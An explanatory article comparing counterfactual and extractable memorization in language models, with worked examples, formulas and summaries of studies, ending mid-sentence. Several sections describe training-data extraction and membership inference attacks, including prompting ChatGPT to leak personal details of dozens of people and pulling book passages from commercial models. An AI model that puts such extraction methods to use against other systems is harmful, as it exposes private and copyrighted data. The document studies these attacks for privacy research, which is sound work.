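# Counterfactual and Extractable Memorization: Two Ways to Score What a Language Model Has Memorised

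## What does it mean to score how far a model has memorised something?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of writing, called the training data, by adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts each piece of that writing well from the pieces before it. Most of what a model learns this way is general, such as spelling, grammar, and the usual shape of a recipe or a news report. But a model can also store a particular passage well enough to reproduce it word for word, which researchers call memorization.

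Memorisation raises practical worries about copyright and privacy. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and attached a 127-page exhibit showing GPT-4 continuing Times articles verbatim from their opening sentences, according to a Stanford AI Lab summary of its own memorisation research. Training data can also contain phone numbers, medical records and other details that nobody meant to republish. There is also a scientific question of how much of a model's success on a text comes from having trained on that text.

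Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) surveyed the field in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* and found no universally accepted definition of memorization. Some researchers count only exact copies. Others count near-copies, or the link between a person's name and phone number, or a fact that the model restates in new words. Counterfactual and extractable memorization are two of the definitions in use. Both score individual training texts, but they use quite different experiments.

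### Tokens, prompts and near-duplicates

Models handle text as tokens. Software splits the text into these units before training, and they can be common words, fragments of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that 50 tokens correspond to about 25 words, or 127 characters, in the training data of the models tested.

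At each point in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually comes next more probable. It does this in the same way for rules and quotations, so the operation that raises the probability of "5" after "1 2 3 4" also raises the probability of a stranger's phone number after that stranger's name.

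A trained language model generates text by extending a prompt one token at a time. The rule for choosing each token is called a decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same continuation. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the output varies from run to run. Top-k sampling, a common compromise, draws only from the k most probable tokens and is identical to greedy decoding when k = 1.

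Whether a model reproduces a passage depends partly on the decoding method. Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding prints the passage every time, while sampling prints it with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about once in 200 attempts. This probability is called the passage's generation probability. Greedy decoding can print a passage even when its generation probability is tiny. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives an example in which the first token has a probability of 99% and each of the next 49 is the most likely token at only 1%. Greedy decoding still produces the passage, though its generation probability is $9.9 \times 10^{-99}$.

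In a typical test, a researcher splits a training passage in two, prompts the model with the opening, or prefix, and checks whether it produces the rest, or suffix. In an example from Carlini's team, the prefix is "My phone number is" and the suffix is "555-6789". Small changes to the prompt can greatly affect how much memorised text the model produces. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi. When the prompt was "pi is 3.14159", it produced the first 799.

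The web text used to train language models contains a lot of repetition. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a single 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Near-duplicates, which differ from another training text only in small details such as a name, a date or a comma, are harder to deal with than exact copies. For example, two pages in C4 advertise holiday flights in almost identical words, but one offers Halifax to Basel and the other Maui to Dubrovnik. The team's software flagged 3.04% of the documents in C4 as near-duplicates, and 13.63% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. One cluster of near-duplicates in C4 held 250,933 pages. Anyone who wants to know what a model would do without a certain text has to account for this repetition, because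 deleting one copy leaves the others in place.

### The two definitions

Counterfactual memorization is how much better models perform on a text when it was in their training data than when it was not. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) introduced the measure for language models. Measuring it requires training many models on different portions of the data.

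Extractable memorization is a single trained model's ability to reproduce a training text when given a suitable prompt. Measuring it requires no retraining. The most common version prompts the model with the text's own opening, and many researchers call this discoverable memorization. Carlini's team called it "extractable", but later work reserves that word for data that a prompt of any kind can elicit, as *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) notes.

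Extraction is narrower than memorization in the loose sense. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes memorization as an unusually high probability for one specific training sequence, and points out that a model can encode a sequence that no prompt reliably makes it produce. So a failed extraction does not show that a text wasn't memorised.

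Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *TRAP* that most memorization scores compare the probability a model gives to some tokens with the probability under a reference, and that the choice of reference determines what counts as memorization. For the counterfactual score, the reference is a set of models trained without the text. A plain reproduction test has no reference model. In effect, it compares the model with random guessing among all possible tokens, so everything the model has learned adds to the score, including grammar and the ability to count. This difference explains much of the disagreement between the two scores.

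### Why a score and not a label

It would be simpler to sort a model's outputs into "memorised" and "inferred". The trouble is that a single sentence can be both.

The Stanford researchers report that most models with around seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) can complete the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book verbatim. The sentence ends "perfectly normal, thank you very much". To find out where each word came from, they replaced pieces of the model's internal state with pieces from unrelated text and checked whether the next word changed. The word "thank" depended on the mention of Mr. and Mrs. Dursley earlier in the sentence. The word "much" depended only on "thank" and "very", and anyone who knows English could supply it there without having read the book.

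*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) measured how often a model correctly predicts tokens from passages it never trained on. It compared two copies of one partly trained model. The first went on training with ordinary data, and the second trained on the same data with some new passages mixed in at intervals. The first copy correctly predicted about 25% of roughly 2,000 tokens taken from 120 sequences that the second copy could reproduce. The share is probably higher for ordinary prose in a large model, because the experiment used a small model of 160 million parameters and some of the 120 sequences were passages with their tokens shuffled, which general knowledge does little to help predict.

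The balance also depends on what the model has learned from the rest of the data. Ustaomeroglu's team trained models on synthetic job applications, each with a "portal number". A rule that the text never stated determined this number from six details in the application. When the rule was easy, the models learned it within a few passes over the data and memorised almost nothing. When it was too hard to discover, they could only reduce their errors by tying each number to the applicant's name and identifier. The applications were the same under both kinds of rule apart from the portal numbers, and a reader could not tell from one of those numbers whether a model would store it or calculate it.

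*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point with a thought experiment. An English speaker and a German speaker each learn a paragraph of German until they can recite it perfectly. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words from the ones before, whereas the English speaker had to store something close to a string of letters. It seems natural to say that the English speaker did more memorising, even though the recitals are identical.

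A graded score can capture differences in how far examples are memorised. Researchers who want a label have to choose a cut-off, and the data don't determine where it should go. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) therefore reports continuous scores without setting one. In *Memorisation Cartography*, Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) used the counterfactual score to place five million machine translation examples along a continuum. Extraction tests began as a yes-or-no check of whether greedy decoding produces the suffix, but they can also be graded by the probability that the model generates it.

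### Four training items

The difficulty of ranking texts by memorization shows up in very small cases. Take four invented items from a model's training data:

- The proverb: "A stitch in time saves nine", in the same wording on thousands of websites.
- The notice: "The Marlow Lane footbridge will close on 14 March. Please quote reference 7719-KD-0482." A town council published it once, on one page.
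- The counting sequence: a page that lists the whole numbers from 1 to 400 in order.
- The fact: a sentence stating that Canberra is the capital of Australia, which thousands of other pages also state, in many different wordings.

Which of these has the model memorised most?

The proverb is a strong candidate, because the model will almost certainly finish it. The same is true of widely copied riddles. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), a study of how people and models handle familiar puzzles and altered versions of them, reports that all nine models tested could complete the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth" from its first 40% of words, while no model could complete certain others. The model would finish the proverb just as well if any one website's copy were deleted from its training data, but it would fail if every copy were deleted, because no rule of English leads to "nine".

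Someone interested in dependence on a source will pick the notice. Its reference number appears on only one page, so a model that never trained on that page could produce the number only by extraordinary luck. But the model probably can't recite the notice. Huang's team tested what models retain after seeing a passage once. Their largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced at most about 12 tokens of a passage that shared a training step with 127 others. Real training steps are larger, which dilutes the effect of a single passage further. The item that depends most on its source page may therefore be one that no prompt can extract in full.

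The counting sequence is the opposite case, since a model can recite it at great length but few people would call that memorization. Ghosh's team use almost the same example, noting that many models can count from 1 to 1,000 without needing to have trained on that exact text.

When the thing memorised is a fact, it is hard to say exactly what that thing is. The model can surely name Australia's capital, but it may have no tendency to produce a particular sentence that does so, because the training data contain so many other ways to word the fact. A test for exact wording could miss knowledge that is very secure in the model.

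Each of these verdicts is reasonable, but they do not combine into one ranking, because being easy to recite, depending on a single page and having to come from training data at all are separate properties. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) met the same problem in real data in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*. They began with a public list of passages that the Pythia models, a family built for research, reproduce exactly, supplying the next 32 tokens when given the first 32. Every passage on the list counts as memorised by the usual test, but they still found it necessary to divide the passages into groups. Some, like the proverb, had at least six duplicates in the data. Others followed a repeating or counting pattern, and they doubt that "memorized" is the right word for these. The rest were neither, and the notice would belong with them if a model could recite it. Heavily duplicated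 text made up the majority at every model size, but this last group grew from 4.49% of the total in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. The fact fits none of these groups, because the test selects exact strings and the fact is not tied to one wording.

### A distinction from psychology

Zhang's team based their view of which items should score high on research into human memory. Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, of particular events, from semantic memory, of general knowledge such as the meanings of words. Knowing that "dog" is "Hund" in German is semantic memory, while remembering the lesson in which you learned it is episodic. Zhang's team would like language models to acquire semantic memories and avoid episodic ones, and they designed the counterfactual score to detect the episodic kind. In their own examples, the score should ignore "Paris is a city in France" and catch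 the details of a specific event. On this view, the notice is episodic and the fact about Canberra is semantic.

The analogy helps, but the original distinction is less strict than it sounds. Endel Tulving, the psychologist who proposed it in 1972, spoke of two stores mainly "for the convenience of communication", as quoted in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*. The two kinds of memory also mix within a single act of recall. *A Toaster in the Bathroom* (Zoellner, Heinen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person trying to remember last Wednesday's breakfast, who may confidently name whatever they usually eat. General knowledge fills the gap in the specific memory, just as knowledge of English supplies the "much" in "thank you very much".

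Many psychologists have therefore replaced the two categories with a continuum. Addis and Szpunar (2024), in *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum*, object that one dimension is still not enough, because it combines several properties that can vary separately, including how specific a memory is in time and how personal it is. The same objection applies to language models. The proverb, for example, has fixed wording, like a detail from a single document, but is widely known, like the capital of Australia.

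## How is counterfactual memorization defined and measured?

The counterfactual score comes from research on classifiers, models that assign each input one label from a fixed list, such as "bee" or "bobsled" for a photograph. The best classifiers fit their training data almost perfectly, even mislabelled photographs. No general rule leads to a wrong label, so a classifier can only reproduce it by storing it. Textbook theory treats such memorization as a fault that good training should prevent. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that it is often necessary for accuracy, and defined memorization to make the argument precise.

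Let $S$ be a training set, in which example $i$ has an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$. Let $A$ be the training algorithm and $h$ the classifier it produces. The memorization of example $i$ is

$$\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without example $i$. The definition uses probabilities because training is partly random: the model starts from random parameters and goes through the data in a random order. If 95% of classifiers trained with a certain photograph label it correctly, and only 20% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.75. An ordinary photograph of a bee scores close to zero, because the other bees in the training set are enough to get it right. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score passes some fixed value, such as 0.5.

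A removed example is new data to a model trained without it. The average memorization score over a training set therefore equals, in expectation, accuracy on training data minus accuracy on new data. A classifier that labels 100% of its training examples and 75% of new examples correctly has an average memorization score of about 0.25.

### Why rare cases are worth memorising

A class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, which differ in species, pose and background. A few are common, and a long tail are rare. In a training set of $n$ examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Suppose the classifier can't work out the label of such an example from the rest of the data. The benefit of storing the label then depends on how common the subpopulation is in general. If it makes up roughly $1/n$ of all cases, similar examples are likely to turn up later, and storing the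 label lowers the error rate by an amount on the order of $1/n$. If it is much rarer, storing the label has almost no benefit.

The trouble is that nobody can tell these two situations apart from a single example. A learner that ignores every lone example loses the useful ones along with the useless, and in long-tailed data the useful ones add up. The most accurate policy is to memorise them all, including the oddities and some of the labelling errors. In the simplest version of Feldman's model,

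$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} \;+\; \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of lone examples misclassified},$$

where $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in the training set. As a numerical case, take 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Then $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$ and about 17% of the examples appear only once. By Feldman's calculation, a learner that fails to fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

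This proof concerns an idealised problem, and it carries over to real photographs only if learning one example's label also improves predictions on other members of its subpopulation. Feldman assumes this and considers it likely for neural networks. Differentially private training provides some indirect evidence. It guarantees that no single example changes the resulting model much, which rules out high memorization scores. Feldman cites a private method that reached 82.7% accuracy on a set of photographed house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same models without the guarantee. But private training also adds noise, which can hurt accuracy in other ways.

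If the argument is right, it explains why a training method that stores rare but useful details will also store useless ones. The reference number in the footbridge notice doesn't help a model with any other document, but nothing in the training process marks it as useless.

### From one pair of models to many random subsets

Comparing one model trained on the full dataset with another trained on the dataset minus one example is nearly useless for measuring that example's score. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) stresses that training twice on identical data can yield two different models, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that this variation often hides the effect of removing one example. If accuracy on some text varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between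 two single models has a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is large enough to hide a true effect of 0.03.

Repeating the comparison many times removes the noise but takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026), a study of methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples, used this design to check its estimates. It measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a training set of only 1,024 short sequences of text, with 50 random starting points, which took 2,550 training runs. Applying the same design to two million documents would take about 100 million runs.

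In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) used the same set of models to score every example. They trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so any given example is in the training subset of about 70% of the models and absent from the other 30%. A researcher can score the example by comparing these two groups, then regroup the same models to score the next example without further training. For a given precision, the number of models therefore doesn't grow with the number of examples. Removing examples one at a time, by contrast, takes about five million training runs to estimate every score to within a standard deviation of 0.1 on a 50,000-example dataset.

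They used 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 each for two smaller image datasets. They also proved a bound on the error. If $t$ is the number of models and $p$ is the smaller of the included and excluded fractions, the mean squared error is at most

$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}.$$

For ImageNet, $p = 0.3$ and $t = 2000$, which gives about 0.0024, or a typical error of no more than 0.05. However, the estimate applies to models trained on 70% of the data. Training on a larger fraction would bring the estimate closer to Feldman's original quantity but would leave fewer models trained without each example.

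Feldman and Zhang used the scores to test the argument about rare cases. About 32% of ImageNet's training photographs scored 0.3 or more. When they deleted these photographs and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Deleting the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6 points. The gap is modest, and most of the drop in both cases may come from having a third less data. Still, the memorised group included the mislabelled and ambiguous photographs, whose removal one might expect to help a model. More direct support comes from 1,298 test photographs whose classification depended noticeably on a single memorised training photograph, an effect called influence. Most of these pairs looked alike.

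### The definition for language models

Running text has no labels to get right or wrong, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the probability of a correct label with a general measure of performance, $M$. They also built the random subsets into the definition. For a training text $x$ in a dataset $D$,

$$\operatorname{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\; x \in S}\big[M(A(S),x)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\; x \notin S}\big[M(A(S),x)\big].$$

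The first term is the expected performance on $x$ of a model whose training subset contained $x$, and the second is the expected performance on $x$ of a model whose subset did not. The expectations average over the choice of subset and the randomness of training.

Here $M$ is per-token accuracy, the fraction of tokens in a text that match the model's most probable next token when it is given the true text up to that point. Because the model sees the true text even after a mistake, one error doesn't carry over into later predictions. A per-token accuracy of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean that the model could recite 80% of the text from a prompt.

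To estimate the score, they trained $m$ models, each on an independent random subset containing a fraction $r$ (the inclusion rate) of the dataset. For each text, they then subtracted the mean accuracy of the OUT models (trained without the text) from that of the IN models (trained with it).

In this invented example, we train eight models with $r = 0.25$ and score two of the training items from earlier. Each item should appear in the training subsets of two models on average.

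| Model | Trained on the notice? | Accuracy on the notice | Trained on the counting page? | Accuracy on the counting page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.33 | no | 0.97 |
| 2 | yes | 0.82 | no | 0.97 |
| 3 | no | 0.38 | no | 0.98 |
| 4 | no | 0.31 | no | 0.96 |
| 5 | yes | 0.78 | yes | 0.99 |
| 6 | no | 0.37 | no | 0.97 |
| 7 | no | 0.35 | no | 0.97 |
| 8 | no | 0.36 | yes | 0.97 |

For the footbridge notice, the two IN models average 0.80 and the six OUT models average 0.35, so its score is 0.45. For the counting page, the IN models (5 and 8) average 0.98 and the other six average 0.97, so its score is 0.01. Both scores come from the same eight training runs. The table also shows why relying on one pair of models is risky, since the difference for the notice could range from 0.40 (model 5 minus model 3) to 0.51 (model 2 minus model 4).

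### The main experiment

Zhang and colleagues applied this procedure to C4, RealNews and Wiki40B:en, a collection of English Wikipedia articles. They used the first $2^{21}$ (about 2.1 million) documents of each and trained 400 models per dataset. Each model had about 112 million parameters and was trained on a random quarter of the documents, so a typical document had about 100 IN models and 300 OUT models. If accuracy varied between runs by the 0.05 assumed above, averaging over these groups would reduce the standard deviation of the score to about 0.006.

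Each model trained for 60 epochs, or full passes through its data. Developers usually use far fewer when the dataset is large, but the team chose 60 so that the models would fit their small training subsets well enough for memorization to show. Accuracy on new text had started to fall by about epoch 5.

At the end of training, the RealNews models correctly predicted 47.59% of tokens in their training documents and 31.09% in new ones, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. The gaps for the other two datasets are within half a point of that. The average score should roughly equal this gap, so individual scores can be compared with an average of about 0.16 or 0.17.

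The highest scores in RealNews went to text that doesn't look like ordinary English prose. An old press report typed entirely in capitals scored 0.65. A soup recipe listing ingredients and quantities scored 0.58, as did a page that mixed English and Arabic. News reports of specific events, the episodic material that Zhang's team designed the score to detect, scored lower. For example, a story about a Texas school that withdrew a student's suspension scored 0.28.

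Documents built from templates scored lowest. Two notices about new stock options that differed only in details such as the company, date and prices both scored about 0.036. Wiki40B:en also contains templates, including a standard opening sentence for unincorporated communities in Virginia. An OUT model trained without one of these documents has usually trained on others like it. Across RealNews, the score tends to fall as the number of near-duplicates rises.

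The same pattern appeared when the team grouped documents by website. Scores were high for the United Nations Digital Library, which holds many multilingual documents, and for a site of television listings. They were low for a site that generates a similar page for every American zip code, and fairly low for a news commentary site that often quotes other outlets, possibly because the quoted passages appear elsewhere in the data.

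The hardest documents score low, even though nothing else in the dataset helps to predict them. Many consist of badly formatted text or foreign languages, and even the IN models failed to learn them after 60 epochs. If accuracy is 0.12 for models trained on a document and 0.08 for models trained without it, the score is only 0.04. Strange text can still score high if the models manage to learn it.

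Zhang and colleagues add a document's IN and OUT accuracies to get a measure they call simplicity, and they report that memorization is highest at intermediate simplicity. This is partly a result of arithmetic. If the sum is close to 0, both accuracies must be close to 0, and if it is close to 2, both must be close to 1, so the difference between them can be large only when the sum is in between. A document can therefore have a low memorization score because both accuracies are low or because both are high, and you need the two accuracies to tell which.

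### How many models, and how many epochs?

To check whether 400 models were enough, the team split them into smaller groups and compared how separate groups ranked the documents. Groups of six gave unstable rankings, but agreement began to level off near its maximum at 96 models per group. The ranking from a group of 192 had a correlation of at least 0.992 with the ranking from all 400 on every dataset. That correlation is slightly inflated because the 400 include the 192, but the comparisons between separate groups also suggest that 400 models were enough.

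Scores grew during training, rising at every checkpoint for about 59% of RealNews documents. No document's score fell by a meaningful amount once training had settled down. Scores stayed at or below 0.1 for only 0.5% of documents, and at or below 0.2 for 85%. Most documents therefore showed a little memorization, with a long tail of heavily memorized ones.

The dependence on epochs matters when applying these numbers to a commercial model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a similar design on a larger scale. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a set of C4 documents. Their aim was membership inference, which means guessing whether a text was in a model's training data from how well the model predicts it. To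 do this, they compared each model's behaviour on a text with that of IN and OUT models. They measured success as the probability that the attack ranks a random training text as more likely to have been in the training data than a random text from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5.

After a single epoch on an amount of data suited to the model's size, success stayed below 0.7 for every model. For a model with 140 million parameters, it rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten. In a cleaner comparison that held the total amount of training fixed, a 44-million-parameter model scored 0.620 after one pass over its dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. Repetition makes IN and OUT models easier to tell apart, so the scores Zhang and colleagues measured after 60 epochs are probably much higher than the same documents would get from a single pass.

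### What a score depends on

A text's counterfactual score depends on the training algorithm, the inclusion rate, the rest of the dataset and the measure of performance, as well as on the text itself.

The training algorithm includes the model's design, its size and the number of epochs. Feldman and Zhang found that image models of four different designs memorised much the same photographs, and that the differences between them tracked differences in accuracy. This suggests that moderate changes of design have little effect on which examples are memorised, but it does not establish that a language model a thousand times larger would memorise the same documents as a small one.

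The inclusion rate $r$ determines how much other text each model learns from. At $r = 0.25$, each model in the main experiment trained on about half a million documents. Models trained on all two million would probably predict an unseen document somewhat better, so training on that document would improve their predictions less. For a fixed number of models, the score is least noisy with equal numbers of IN and OUT models, if both groups vary equally. At $r = 0.5$ the score also comes close to the Shapley value, a standard game theory method for dividing credit for a joint result among the participants.

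The effect of the rest of the dataset can be large. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) measured how exposed each image in a dataset of 50,000 was to membership inference. An attack tuned to raise almost no false alarms correctly identified 1.5% of the training images. Leaving the 5,000 most exposed images out of the count would lower that to 0.1%. But when the team deleted those images and retrained, the attack identified 0.6% of the remainder, because images that had been safe were now exposed. Random error can't explain this, since two separate sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical results. The likely reason is that an image that looked ordinary beside stranger ones becomes an outlier when they are gone. The experiment measured attack success, not the counterfactual score, but both compare models trained with and without an example, so the same thing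 should happen with text. If someone deleted every other council notice from a dataset, models that hadn't trained on the footbridge notice would predict it less accurately, and its score would probably rise.

Per-token accuracy, one possible measure of performance, records only whether the model ranks the correct token first. If training on a text raises the correct token's probability from 0.01 to 0.40, but another token has a probability of 0.45, the accuracy doesn't change. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues instead write the counterfactual score with the average log-probability of the tokens, which would increase substantially in this case. Averaging over a whole document also hides short secrets. If a reference number takes up 8 tokens of a 400-token page, memorising it perfectly adds at most 0.02 to the page's accuracy-based score. An auditor who cares about the number should score those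 eight tokens separately.

A deeper objection is that a model can store information about an example without needing it to perform well. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave every training image a second, random label and trained one extra layer to predict it from the network's internal representation of the image. The random labels didn't influence the rest of the network. After ordinary training on ImageNet, the extra layer correctly predicted about 70% of the random labels, so the network's representations must have kept enough detail to distinguish many individual images. Feldman and Zhang found that only about a third of ImageNet images had a counterfactual score of 0.3 or more. The two studies used different networks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the view that the counterfactual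 score measures how much an example was needed, which can be much less than what the model retains about it.

### An average over models

A score of 0.45 describes what a training procedure tends to do with a text, because the definition averages over subsets and training runs. A particular model may have memorised that text more or less than the average. Hayes and colleagues found that this variation can change whether a text is recognised as training data. For many texts, the chance of correct recognition was close to 50%, and it varied between training runs with an average standard deviation of 0.143, so the result could depend on the random seed or on which model was attacked.

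An auditor cannot compute a counterfactual memorization score for a finished model if its developer has released neither the training data nor the means to retrain it. Even the developer would have to train many more models of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their models and datasets were orders of magnitude smaller than was standard at the time, and their data were mainly English. They expect larger models to show more interesting cases, including documents that affect predictions about others with the same meaning but no shared wording.

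Researchers who apply the score to larger models have had to estimate it from fewer training runs. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) measured it for reward models, which are language models fine-tuned to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because fine-tuning takes so much compute, the study held out each pair of answers only five times, and it reports that the resulting scores may be very noisy. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that as few as two models, trained on complementary halves of a dataset, give an estimate that is correct on average at $r = 0.5$, though an estimate from a single pair is noisier than one from 400 models.

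## How is extractable memorization defined and graded?

The definition of extractable memorization comes from privacy research on how much an outsider could get a model to reveal. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* showed that a model can store individual passages word for word even when its average error on its training data is only slightly lower than on other text. For GPT-2, it was about 10% lower. In 2020, the common view was that large models would reveal very little because this gap was so small.

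The researchers had GPT-2 generate a large pool of text and searched it for samples with an unusually high probability. Any model gives a high probability to repetitive text, so they compared each sample's probability with a second measure, such as its probability under a smaller model or how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. They picked 1,800 candidates and confirmed, with help from GPT-2's developers, that 604 were in the training data. Most of these were standard material such as news headlines, error logs and licences, but 32 contained contact details and 35 contained random-looking strings such as identification codes.

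The researchers defined a string as extractable if some prefix makes it the model's most likely continuation. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because a prompt that asks the model to repeat a sentence would make almost any string extractable. They avoided this by using only short prompts.

They also added a count to separate worrying cases from harmless ones. A string is "k-eidetic memorized" if it is extractable and appears in at most k training documents. The proverb from the four training items would qualify only with k in the thousands, while the reference number in the footbridge notice would qualify with k = 1. The document count partly substitutes for the OUT models in a counterfactual experiment, because it shows how many other documents the model could have learned the string from.

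However, a string with k = 1 can still appear many times in training. One 87-character random string occurred ten times in a single document, and GPT-2 went through its data about 12 times, so the string came up roughly 120 times. Another document listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them hundreds of times. Given the standard opening of such a link and 10,000 attempts, the largest GPT-2 produced every tested link that occurred at least 33 times, and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version produced none of the tested links.

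### The test with k tokens of context

The attack on GPT-2 could show that memorised text existed, but not how much there was. Carlini and colleagues reversed the procedure in 2022 by starting from the training data. They call a string $s$ extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contains $s$ preceded by a $k$-token prefix $p$, and the model produces $s$ when prompted with $p$ under greedy decoding. Here $k$ is the length of the prompt, not a number of documents. They used a 50-token $s$ throughout.

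They mainly tested the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, EleutherAI's public dataset of about 800 gigabytes of books, code, web pages and other text. Running the test on the whole dataset with the largest model would have taken one graphics processor more than 30 years, so they had to sample. A uniform random sample would have contained hardly any heavily duplicated passages, because these make up a tiny share of the distinct sequences in the data.

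They therefore built a second sample that gave duplicated and long passages far more weight. For each length from 50 to 500 tokens, in steps of 50, they sorted sequences into narrow bands by number of copies, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861, and drew 1,000 from each band. This gave roughly 50,000 sequences of each length.

On this sample, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 19 percentage points to the share of sequences that a model could complete. The share also rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, whereas more copies tend to lower a text's counterfactual score. Longer prompts increased the share too, from 33% with 50 tokens of context to 65% with 450 for the 6-billion-parameter model.

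Those two percentages come from a sample that deliberately over-represents duplicated text, so they don't mean the model had memorised a third or two-thirds of the Pile. In a uniform sample, the same model reproduced the last 50 tokens of 1,000-token sequences only 7% of the time. After allowing for passages that GPT-2 could complete without having trained on the Pile, Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 1% of the dataset was extractable.

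Larger models also memorised more in other model families, but the amount varied enormously between families. Meta's OPT models were trained on a deduplicated dataset that only partly overlapped with the Pile, and the 66-billion-parameter OPT reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. Duplication also predicted memorization less consistently. In T5, a Google family that learns by filling in missing words, sequences with 138 to 158 copies were easier to complete than sequences with 159 to 196. The less duplicated group contained many sequences that were mostly blank space. The three regularities are therefore useful within a family of similar models, but an auditor can't use them to work out how much an unfamiliar model has memorised.

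### Extractable by whom?

The 2022 test uses the training data to write its prompts, which most outsiders can't do. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, therefore call a training example *extractably* memorised only if an adversary without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. They use *discoverable* memorisation for the case where the prompt is the example's own prefix. Satvaty and colleagues use these terms in their survey and call the version with a fixed prompt length "k-discoverable" to avoid confusion with the older term.

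The broad sense of extractable memorization covers both situations. The narrower sense matters when the concern is what a stranger could obtain. If GPT-Neo can complete the footbridge notice only when prompted with its first sentence, someone who has never seen the notice may have no way to extract the reference number.

Nasr and colleagues measured how much the two categories overlap. They prompted the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo with short random snippets of Wikipedia, generated several hundred billion tokens, and searched the output for sequences already tested by prompting the model with their own prefixes.

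| | Appeared in the generated text | Did not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Model completed it from its own prefix | 1,799 | 3,211 |
| Model did not complete it from its own prefix | 618 | 11,019 |

Random prompting recovered about 36% of the sequences that the own-prefix test had found. This is a lot for a method that does not target particular passages, and the yield was still growing when the experiment ended. Random prompting also produced 618 sequences that the own-prefix test had missed. This is more surprising, because researchers often treat discoverable memorization as an upper limit on what an attacker could extract. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the own-prefix test missed these sequences because it used greedy decoding.

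Commercial models have leaked training text too. The same researchers spent about $200 on queries to a version of ChatGPT and obtained more than 10,000 training passages, including personal details of dozens of people. They notified OpenAI and gave it 90 days to fix the problem before publishing. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reported that four commercial models produced long, nearly exact passages from the first Harry Potter book. The longest was 9,070 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 821 words for GPT-4.1.

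### From yes or no to a grade

The definitions so far sort passages into two classes. The simplest way to grade passages on a scale instead is to find the shortest prefix that makes the model complete each one. If a model finishes the proverb after "A stitch in" but needs three full sentences before it finishes some other passage, the proverb is easier to extract. But a prompt's effectiveness depends on more than its length. For example, GPT-2 produced far more digits of pi when two extra words in the prompt identified the digits.

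Another approach grades the output by its similarity to the original. An exact-match test rejects a 50-token continuation that differs by one comma, although most readers would call it a copy. Satvaty and colleagues describe an experiment that accepted any continuation scoring above 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. The choice of 0.75 came from inspecting examples, and the resulting labels don't always agree with human judgement. Accepting approximate matches can double the amount of memorization a test finds. Some developers now publish rates for both exact and approximate copies. In the report on Google's *Gemma 2* (2024), the approximate rate is higher but still low.

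The third scale is the generation probability. For a prefix $c$ and a suffix of $T$ tokens $s_1, \dots, s_T$, it is

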